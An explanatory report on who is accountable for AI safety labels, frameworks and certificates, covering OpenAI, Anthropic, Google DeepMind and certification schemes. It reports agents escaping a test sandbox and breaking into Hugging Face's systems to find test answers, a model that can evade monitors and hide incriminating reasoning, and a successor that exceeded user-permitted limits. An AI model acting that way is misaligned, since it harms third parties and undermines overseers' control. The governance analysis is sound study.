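# Who Is Accountable for AI Safety Labels and Consensus Claims

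## What safety labels and consensus claims are, and what accountability for them means

An AI safety label is a short notice, grade or mark that gives users a judgement of how safe an AI system is. A consensus claim is a statement that a group of experts, companies or governments shares a view, for instance about how dangerous AI systems are or what their makers should do. Both are types of safety claim, which are public statements that a system, or a company's handling of it, meets some level of safety. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish these claims, as do certifiers, ministries and panels of scientists. Customers, insurers and legislators rely on them because few outsiders can test a large AI model themselves.

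A claim that an AI system is safe means little until its author names the harm, the level of risk and the conditions of use, because "safety" can refer to very different harms. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of company practices compiled for the AI Safety Summit that November, defines safety as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI. That definition covers both bad medical advice from a chatbot and the theft of a model.

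### The forms of safety claim

| Form | What it is | What its issuer asserts | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety label | A short notice, grade or mark for users | The product meets the conditions for that label | What the conditions are, and who looked |
| Model card or system card | The document a developer publishes with a model, giving its uses, limits, test results and safeguards | The developer has disclosed this information | Whether anything is missing, and whether the results are good enough |
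| Safety framework | A developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what must be in place before it trains or releases a model | A process exists | Whether staff follow it |
| Risk report | A developer's periodic written argument about the level of risk its models pose | The evidence supports that level of risk | Whether an outsider with the same evidence would agree |
| Certificate | A written finding by a body other than the maker that a product or organisation meets a stated standard | The product or organisation passed an assessment | Whether the standard covers the harm in question |
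| Conformity mark | A symbol on a product or its papers declaring that it meets a set of legal or technical requirements | The product meets those requirements | Whether the maker or an outside body did the assessing |
| Consensus statement | A text that its issuers present as the shared view of a group | These people or bodies agree | Who chose them, and how far each one agrees with each sentence |

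Every assertion in the third column can be true of a dangerous system. A system card that reports alarming test results in full is honest, and a company can have an excellent framework but ignore it. Certificates and audits also become outdated, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a finding that was accurate on the day of the assessment may mislead within days or weeks. They propose that auditors attach explicit conditions to each finding and let it lapse once those conditions no longer hold.

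Their paper also shows the problem with inferring agreement from a list of names. It has 48 authors from universities, companies and research groups, and a note on the first page explains that authorship does not mean endorsement of every claim, except for the corresponding author. Anyone who cited the paper as 48 experts agreeing on, say, a particular level of auditing would be claiming more than the authors did. By contrast, people who sign a consensus statement do endorse its text, though they may have settled on vague wording to reach agreement.

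Some claims are also much easier to check than others. The UK government asked developers to define their risk thresholds (the level of risk at which a company must act) so specifically that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. This standard is useful for safety claims in general. "The model refused 98 of 100 requests in this test set" meets it, but "We test our models in a secure environment" does not, at least until someone specifies what the environment is secure against.

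### Five roles

In this report, a person or organisation is accountable for a claim when they must justify it to someone who can impose a consequence if it is false. Whether they are accountable depends on who fills five roles.

The writer drafts the claim and usually sits closest to the evidence. The approver can change the text or hold it back. The checker compares the claim with the evidence behind it. The disputer has standing to challenge the claim and get an answer, whereas nobody has to reply to a complaint on social media. Employees often have the best grounds for a challenge but may risk their jobs by making one. Whoever bears the penalty might face a fine, lose a certificate or contract, or be dismissed.

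One body can hold several of these roles, and it is fine for a developer's staff to write a system card that a senior colleague approves. Accountability is weaker when the same company also does the only checking and no outsider has standing to dispute the result. The UK government's 2023 menu of practices lists reporting about models, evaluation by outsiders and internal accountability separately, and doing the first does not accomplish the other two.

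Standards bodies distinguish between first-, second- and third-party assessment. In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the developer examines its own system. It has the fullest access and the strongest interest in a good result. In a second-party assessment, a customer or partner examines the system. For example, a hospital might try a diagnostic tool on its own records before buying it. The customer has an incentive to find faults and can refuse to buy, but it tests for its own purposes and has no duty to tell anyone else what it found. In a third-party, or independent, assessment, the examiner is a body with no stake in the outcome.

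Independence is a matter of degree. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" to mean rigorous third-party verification of the most advanced developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. They contrast this with companies "checking their own homework". According to them, most outside assessments in early 2026 relied on public information and publicly available products. When developers gave assessors more access, they did so under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

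The paper ranks audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and only an auditor at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company. The authors place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible. Some of them work for organisations that sell or carry out assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. Their low estimate of what today's audits can establish is more credible because it runs against that interest.

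### One claim and five roles: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. The models worked as agents, meaning they took actions through software tools instead of only producing text, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents left the test environment built to contain them, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model and that no human directed the agents.

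The claim at issue is that this kind of testing was under control. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight. This is the state's paraphrase, and the allegation is not a finding. OpenAI (2026) made a similar claim after the break-in, writing in its first statement, on 21 July, that its benchmarks run in "a highly isolated environment". Five weeks later, a heading in OpenAI's technical report still described the environment for such tests as secure, above a passage that explains how the agents got out.

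Most readers would take "secure" in the heading as a statement about the result. OpenAI could defend it as a description of the process, since the text under the heading describes what the company designed the environment to do, given its understanding of the threat at the time. Many safety claims have the same ambiguity, which matters for accountability because an issuer can say it was only describing the process when something goes wrong.

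OpenAI filled the writer's role. The July statement lists the company as its author, and it also wrote the dated updates, the August summary and the technical report. Nearly everything the public knows about events inside OpenAI's network therefore comes from the party whose claim is in question. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI itself reported even the most striking figure in the state's case, that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

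Who approved the description of the environment is much harder to say. The July statement names no such person. It does mention the company's Safety and Security Committee, but as the overseer of the review that followed the break-in. Decisions about the test itself have left more of a trail:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
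- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident and began closing the gaps it had found.
- On 7 July the tests resumed. OpenAI does not name whoever took that decision in its account of the day.
- On 8 July agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI says that the significance of the earlier signs was "not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the response on 5 July. Its own responders had connected some of those signs to the test eight days earlier, but that knowledge had not reached the people whose approval would have mattered. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a quicker response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning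 signs and failed to act on them.

After the event, OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what had happened, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the models' behaviour and publish their own report. OpenAI mentions no outsider who had examined the test environment before July. In practice, the first external check came from Hugging Face's security staff, who caught and stopped an intrusion without knowing whose it was.

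California alleges that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. But OpenAI says that its own monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and that its staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and notified Hugging Face. In both accounts, the break-in had been over for about a week before OpenAI understood that its agents were responsible.

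Many people disputed the claim. Hugging Face was in a sense the first, when it published a notice on 16 July and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had the best evidence of any outsider, but within days it was also OpenAI's partner. OpenAI admitted it to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work, and ended the July statement with a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive. None of this shows that Hugging Face held anything back, but being harmed by the intrusion did not make it independent of OpenAI.

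Others could only ask OpenAI for information. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, said the company should share "far more details". Fifteen states joined in a demand for transparency. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI had "released" the model, whereas OpenAI says it was for internal research only. Critics without access make mistakes of this kind, and a company can then respond to the mistake without addressing the complaint.

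California was in a stronger position because it could compel OpenAI to provide information. It served the company with an investigative subpoena on 29 September, more than two months after the company's first statement, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

The remaining element is the penalty, and on KQED's reading, California's law on the most advanced AI models would have attached no consequence to OpenAI staying silent. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to notify a state office of critical safety incidents within 15 days. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes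 the kind of test OpenAI was running. Developers would report even a covered incident to the state, not to the public. This is a news organisation's interpretation, and a court might read the statute differently.

OpenAI withdrew the research model, delayed some large training runs and accepted stricter controls that slowed its research. It chose these measures itself, so they are a poor substitute for a penalty that someone else can impose. In July, someone filled the writer's role, but it was unclear who filled the approver's, and OpenAI has named no outside checker. Disputers had to wait for evidence and then for a subpoena. California sued under its general law in November, but no court has yet ruled, so it is still undecided whether anyone will face a penalty.

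### Why the kind of evidence matters

The incident also shows why it makes sense to consider each kind of evidence on accountability separately. Written rules show who should decide. Someone who read only OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and the company's remarks about it would expect the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee to make decisions about dangerous models. Cases show who did decide, and on 27 June the on-call staff advised letting the test continue. But this is only one case, and it is public largely because Hugging Face caught the intruder and OpenAI then chose to publish. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed containment failures, and that silence from the rest did not mean they had none. Counts of published documents can cover the whole industry, but they measure what companies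 publish, not what they do. Experiments can isolate a single cause, such as who pays the auditor, in settings simpler than a real company. Statutes and lawsuits show which false claims a court could punish, and court records show how often one has.

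## Who approves a finding of safety under company rules

Under OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive or a designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Advisers can recommend against a release and the board can reverse the decision, but neither has to approve it first. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eleven other developers with safety frameworks, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. OpenAI and these four companies all issued new or revised frameworks between February and June 2026.

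These texts assign authority, but developers rarely publish the minutes, votes or rejected advice that would show how anyone used it.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model can reach the High level, where it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly worse, or the Critical level, where it opens an unprecedented one. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

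The steps from test result to release are as follows:

1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The framework does not specify which team writes it.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments, reads the report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research.
3. Staff write a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could come about, how well the planned protections work and what risk remains.
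4. The Safety Advisory Group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes alternatives.
5. The chief executive or designee decides, and in doing so accepts whatever risk remains.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it.
7. For major releases, OpenAI publishes the test results and its reasons, with redactions where it thinks them necessary.

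The Safety Advisory Group depends heavily on the leadership it advises. Leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", in the framework's wording.

If one person makes the decision, it is clear who has to justify it, whereas committee members can each shift responsibility to the others. A company may also need to act quickly in an emergency. But the framework already has a fast track for urgent reports, so urgency only partly explains why leadership can bypass the group altogether.

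The board's power to reverse a decision is a real check only if directors learn about decisions they might want to reverse. OpenAI promises the Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" and lets it ask for information, but does not require the chief executive to tell the committee about each rejected recommendation. The company promises to give the public its reasoning for a release, but not the group's recommendation. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how a concern passes through thresholds, tests, safeguard design, internal review and selective disclosure before it appears in a system card. Outsiders see only the result, which may omit earlier disagreements.

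The chain is also designed mainly for releases. It covers some agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and the company can choose to assess a model during development. But on 27 June, before the Hugging Face break-in, its on-call staff decided to keep an internal test running, and a decision of that kind does not obviously trigger any of the seven steps.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, and the new document refers readers back to it for decisions about releases. However, the *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of risk for EU purposes. It also commits the company to documenting why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine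 that judgement. This resembles the expiry conditions that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to attach to their findings, but here OpenAI attaches the conditions to its own findings.

Over the summer, OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which staffed these steps, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports. The governance framework published in May still listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it. Other teams may do the work equally well, but outsiders now know even less about who writes the reports that the Safety Advisory Group reads.

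### Anthropic

Under the 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, jointly made the final determination about a model's capabilities and safeguards. If they decided to go ahead without stronger safeguards, they first had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors.

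Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, made Risk Reports central. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that these reports go further than system cards because they assess both overall and marginal risk and give the company's reasons for proceeding. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's own models add to the danger already posed by everyone else's. If a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, both the board and the Trust must approve it.

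This is a stronger check than OpenAI's because the directors and trustees must approve before the company can act. But it applies only in that special case, and Anthropic's management writes the argument that determines whether the case arises. A report that found the overall risk acceptable would not need to mention competitors.

The Trust gained further powers on 29 April, when version 3.2 took effect. According to Anthropic's change log, the Trust may now request external review of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers, and the company has to brief it regularly. A trustee who distrusts a report can therefore get a second opinion. OpenAI's framework allows its own advisers to seek one but leaves this to their discretion.

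### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google has more review bodies, and it is harder to tell how they relate to each other. Google (2026) says Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. An AGI Futures Council complements the forum and includes senior managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes two more bodies. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice-president Helen King, checks projects against Google's AI principles and advises the teams. Co-founder Shane Legg leads the AGI Safety Council.

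Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) contains the company's rules on severe risks. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, staff must prepare a safety case, an argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. An "appropriate corporate governance body" must then approve the safety case before general release. The Launch Review forum seems the most likely body, but this is an inference from two separate documents. A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the framework as improved overall but its new governance section as thin. It also criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

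The table compares the three companies for which at least part of the chain is known. "Unconfirmed" means it is not established who holds the role under the current rules.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the internal report | Staff, with no team specified | Staff | Staff, as a safety case |
| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Unconfirmed | Responsibility and Safety Council advises on projects |
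| Decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 edition) | Launch Review forum |
| Must also approve | Nobody | Board and Trust, if the case rests partly on marginal risk | Unconfirmed |
| Can overrule | Board | Board and Trust, by withholding that approval | Unconfirmed |
| Is told | Safety and Security Committee; employees on request, in summary | Trust, through regular briefings | Unconfirmed |
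| Public account | System card with results and reasons | System cards and Risk Reports | Model cards |

The table omits Meta and xAI because their approvers are unconfirmed at every step. Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework on 8 April. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version more rigorous and announces a safety report on the Muse Spark model alongside it. xAI's current framework took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026). xAI received one of three failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but the grade does not show who must approve a release.

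### What a dissenter inside the company can do

Under OpenAI's framework, a member of the Safety Advisory Group who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has no recorded vote and no appeal if the chair disagrees. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning, but the records might not include the minority view. If the whole group objects and the chief executive releases the model anyway, the group has no formal way to take the matter to the board, although the board could ask for the records.

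Other employees can request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. Under a separate policy, they can also raise concerns about violations of the framework or about how the company is implementing it, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate these concerns. This seems broad enough to cover an employee who thinks managers followed the procedure but misread the evidence. But nobody has to delay the release during an investigation, so it might find that the employee was right only after the model is in use.

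The 2025 edition of Anthropic's policy let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also helped make the decisions staff were most likely to complain about. The policy partly addressed this conflict by requiring a way to escalate complaints about the officer's own conduct to members of the board. This covers breaches of the rules, but it is less clear that it helps someone who thinks the officer followed the rules and made a bad decision. No recorded vote, appeal or route to the board is confirmed in the current frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

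Developers could make a fairly easy improvement by stating in each system card whether their internal advisers recommended release. Outsiders would then know when management had overruled the advisers, and the company wouldn't have to identify any individual.

### Who may rewrite the rules

Approval chains offer limited protection if the people they bind can change them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, but leadership decides, as it does with releases. Under the newer governance framework, more people can propose changes, including the head of security and the general counsel, and the legal department manages the process. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", which is weaker than approval. OpenAI must publish those changes and its justification within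 30 days, so the public learns of them afterwards.

Anthropic made the most disputed change of 2026 when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing. The earlier policy tied each level of capability to a set of required safeguards. Its 2025 edition already allowed the company to continue with interim measures instead of pausing if it could reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

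The argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may achieve very little. A company months ahead of its rivals can wait while it builds safeguards, but if they are level with it, customers and researchers move to them, and developers who may be less careful still produce equally capable models. On this view, the old pledge would either have been broken or have done harm. GovAI notes one compensating feature of the change. Anthropic can use Risk Reports to signal that it considers the risk from the industry as a whole unacceptably high, even when it decides to proceed.

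Critics saw the new policy as a retreat, and Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The policy is open to at least two good objections. First, the leading developers are usually close together, so a promise that binds only a company with a significant lead will seldom bind anyone. Second, the company judges the size of its own lead, and does so when a pause would hurt it most. A commitment that a company can rewrite once it becomes burdensome is a statement of intent, and readers should have treated the original pledge as one too.

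OpenAI's framework has a similar escape clause with more conditions. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Outsiders can check some of these conditions, but a company's estimate of its own lead is harder to check because it depends on what the company knows about unreleased models.

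Still, OpenAI paused some of its training in August without any rival having to do the same, so "the end of voluntary pauses" turned out to be too strong. Revisions don't always loosen the rules, either. One in April gave the Trust new powers.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first test of OpenAI's rules for a Critical model. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model, a conclusion it said it had reached "last night". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

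A model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such systems from a general instruction. As evidence for this rating, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits. Because Astra might have seen that test's answers in training, staff built another from 20 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. A finding like this is more believable because it brings the company extra costs and scrutiny.

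The second finding, that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, permitted its release but is much harder to check. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. These are large improvements, but the framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk, so two careful readers of the same results could disagree about whether Astra passed. Under the UK government's test for a good threshold, observers with the same information should agree on whether it has been met. The Critical rating fits that test reasonably well, but the release finding fits it badly.

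Some of the evidence also looked weaker within a week. On 9 September OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how the simulation related to the model's training, and added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. At launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had already reported that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating reasoning and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. This result is awkward because monitoring was one of the layers of protection OpenAI relied on for the release. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it, but the overview does not explain how much weight the Safety Advisory Group gave it, or whether the group discussed it.

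It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule on development. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company must "halt further development" of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version gives example safeguards only for High models, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

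In the meantime, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, continued smaller runs under tighter controls, and restarted a large run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI could argue that the controls it announced on 7 August were the specification, so it met the condition for continuing almost at once. A sceptic could reply that a company that writes the standard during a halt can make the halt as short as it likes. The framework leaves this question to OpenAI's leadership, which also wants the model finished.

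OpenAI's posts of 7 August and 1 September attribute every conclusion to "we" and do not mention the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or the board's committee. The published rules imply that the group made a recommendation and that the chief executive or a designee accepted the remaining risk, but the posts do not confirm this. The decision-maker also had commercial reasons to accept the risk. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. However, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, which meant giving up some of those sales at first.

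### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Less is known about OpenAI's decision to shelve a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September, and Reuters relayed the story in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what users had permitted it to do. Four weeks before the report, OpenAI had advertised progress on this as one of Astra's main strengths.

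The shelving suggests that bad test results can stop a commercially valuable product at OpenAI, which the text of the framework alone could not establish. It doesn't show whose judgement prevailed. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended against release and persuaded the chief executive, leadership may have acted before the group reported, or directors may have stepped in. The rules allow all three, but each would imply a different degree of influence for the advisers.

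Under its disclosure rule, OpenAI promises to publish its findings and reasoning for major deployments. A model that it never releases is not a deployment, so outsiders are unlikely to learn what the company found about it.

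## How product labels, certificates and conformity marks are issued

Labels and certificates are often no more independent than OpenAI's finding that one of its own models is safe enough to release, but buyers can more easily see that OpenAI's finding comes from the seller. The company behind the product does all the assessing under Singapore's information card for chatbots and, in most cases, under the EU's CE marking. Under Singapore's accreditation scheme for AI testers and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, an outside body examines an organisation rather than the AI system a customer will use.

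In the table's EU column, a notified body is an outside assessor that a government has designated, and a market surveillance authority is a regulator that polices products on sale.

| | Chatbot info card | Tester accreditation | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | CE marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the criteria | Singapore's regulator | AI Verify Foundation | ISO and IEC | EU legislators, with details in European standards |
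| Assesses | The company offering the chatbot | AI Verify Foundation | Certifier | Provider, or a notified body in some cases |
| Signs | The same company | AI Verify Foundation | Certifier | Provider |
| How long it lasts | No expiry date | 12 months | Three years, with yearly audits | Until a substantial change; a notified body's certificate lasts four or five years at most |
| Can withdraw it | The same company | The foundation, by refusing renewal | Certifier | Notified body (certificate); market surveillance authority (product) |
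| Who can complain | Users, to the company | No route in the pre-launch terms | Anyone, to the certifier | Anyone, to the market surveillance authority |

### Singapore's chatbot info card

In July 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked companies to publish a plain-language card for each chatbot they offer to the public. The company offering the chatbot, called the deployer, fills in the card. According to IMDA, the card should answer four questions that local users raised in interviews: what the chatbot can and cannot do, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data, and how to report a problem.

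The card needs at least one "substantive" disclosure under each question. For the question on safety, a warning that the chatbot makes factual errors and that users should check its answers before important decisions would be enough, but "We take safety seriously" would not. The deployer should also show a short safety statement and a link to the card when someone first uses the chatbot.

IMDA suggests that deployers go further and name each risk, the safeguards against it, how they know the safeguards work and what precautions users should take. But deployers don't have to publish test scores to show that a safeguard works. They can give a general description of their testing or an assurance statement instead, so two companies could fill in this part in much the same words after very different amounts of testing. A deployer that builds on another company's model also doesn't have to vouch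 for things it cannot verify, such as that company's internal safety tests. This is fair to the deployer, which would otherwise be guessing, but the card may therefore be least informative about the model that produces the answers.

Deployers should update the card when a change meaningfully affects users, such as a switch to a model that responds differently on sensitive topics. Minor upgrades don't require an update, and deployers decide which upgrades are minor.

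The guidelines don't provide for IMDA to approve cards or hear complaints about them. IMDA argues that deployers know their own products best and that a universal safety threshold may be impractical because risks vary so much. It wants companies to state their own commitments so that the public can hold companies to them. The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display 'info cards'* reports that the minister responsible, Josephine Teo, compared the card to a medicine label. The two are similar in format, but a regulator reviews a medicine's label before the medicine goes on sale.

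Google, Meta, Singapore Airlines and several other organisations told IMDA that they intended to use the guidelines as a reference over the following six to twelve months, but this does not commit them to publishing a card. The government has not suggested that it will make the guidelines compulsory either. In a written answer to parliament on 5 August, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI (2026)) said only that the guidelines "encourage" deployers to explain their chatbots' limits and safeguards.

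### Accreditation for AI testers

A deployer that wants outside evidence for its card can hire a testing firm, but it may struggle to tell a good firm from a bad one. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, complained in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) that many testers may only run public test questions or generic attack prompts against a client's system. He thinks proper tests must fit the application, its tools and its data.

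Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme is meant to help buyers choose. Teo announced it on 18 May 2026, according to the country's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026). It was due by the end of September and started on 14 October. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the first five accredited firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

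The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA, runs the scheme. It checks the testing services a firm claims to offer against guidance such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on large language models. The kit covers five main risks and the tests suited to each. The Foundation also examines the firm's track record, finances and capacity. Its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* also requires a commitment to business activity in Singapore, which has more to do with building a local industry than with competence.

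The foundation recognises each accredited firm for specific testing competencies, according to IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, so a buyer needs to check which ones. IMDA published its first guide to testing AI agents on the day the foundation named the five firms. The foundation is very unlikely to have used the finished guide to assess them, so their accreditation is weak evidence that they can test agents well.

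The foundation warns that accreditation doesn't guarantee that any AI system is safe. A tester examines an agreed set of risks at one point in time, and the result doesn't cover later changes to the system. The client is responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

The foundation does not charge firms, so it has one less reason to be lenient. But it also introduces accredited firms to potential customers and wants the market to grow, so it has some interest in accrediting many firms. Advai and Ernst & Young, two of the seven firms that showed early interest in May, are missing from the first batch. They may have failed, be waiting for a decision or never have applied, and a buyer would view each case differently. The terms the foundation published before the launch contain no procedure for withdrawing accreditation during the year or for complaining about an accredited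 firm, though its contracts with the firms may cover both.

ISO, the international standards organisation, may give testers a firmer standard to follow. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes the proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers testing generative AI with benchmarks and simulated attacks. It is meant to make test results reproducible and comparable, which would let a buyer set one tester's report against another's.

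### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, in December 2023. A company that follows it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, audits itself and fixes the problems it finds. ISO and IEC don't certify anyone. Certifiers audit companies against the standard, and national accreditation bodies use another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, to check that the certifiers are competent.

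Accreditation for this standard is recent. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* gives 17 February 2025 as the programme's starting date. Later that year, the British accreditation body UKAS was close to approving a first group of seven certifiers, and twelve more were applying. BSI (2025), a British certifier in that group, announced in November that it was the first to be accredited by UKAS. It already had accreditation from the Dutch equivalent.

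A certifier can also sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation. BSI warns of a "wild west" of unchecked providers, and although it profits from this warning, the risk is real. A buyer can address it fairly easily by asking which body, if any, accredited the certifier.

Certification takes place in the following steps:

1. The company defines the scope, meaning the parts of its business and the AI activities that the certificate will cover.
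2. Auditors read its policies and records to see whether it is ready for a full audit.
3. They then interview staff and sample records to find out whether the company does what its policies require.
4. The company corrects any serious failures.
5. Someone at the certifier who did not take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.
6. The certifier returns at least once a year and carries out a full renewal audit before the certificate expires after three years. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company stops meeting the standard.

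None of these steps establishes that a model is safe, mainly because the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. If a company decides to tolerate harmful answers to 5% of dangerous requests, measures a rate of 4% and records both figures, an auditor could find that its process works as the standard requires, while a customer might consider 4% far too high. Auditors may also review records of model tests without repeating the tests. The certification covers the company's process, not its product, so ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certified companies from placing the certification mark on a product or using it in a way that suggests the product conforms.

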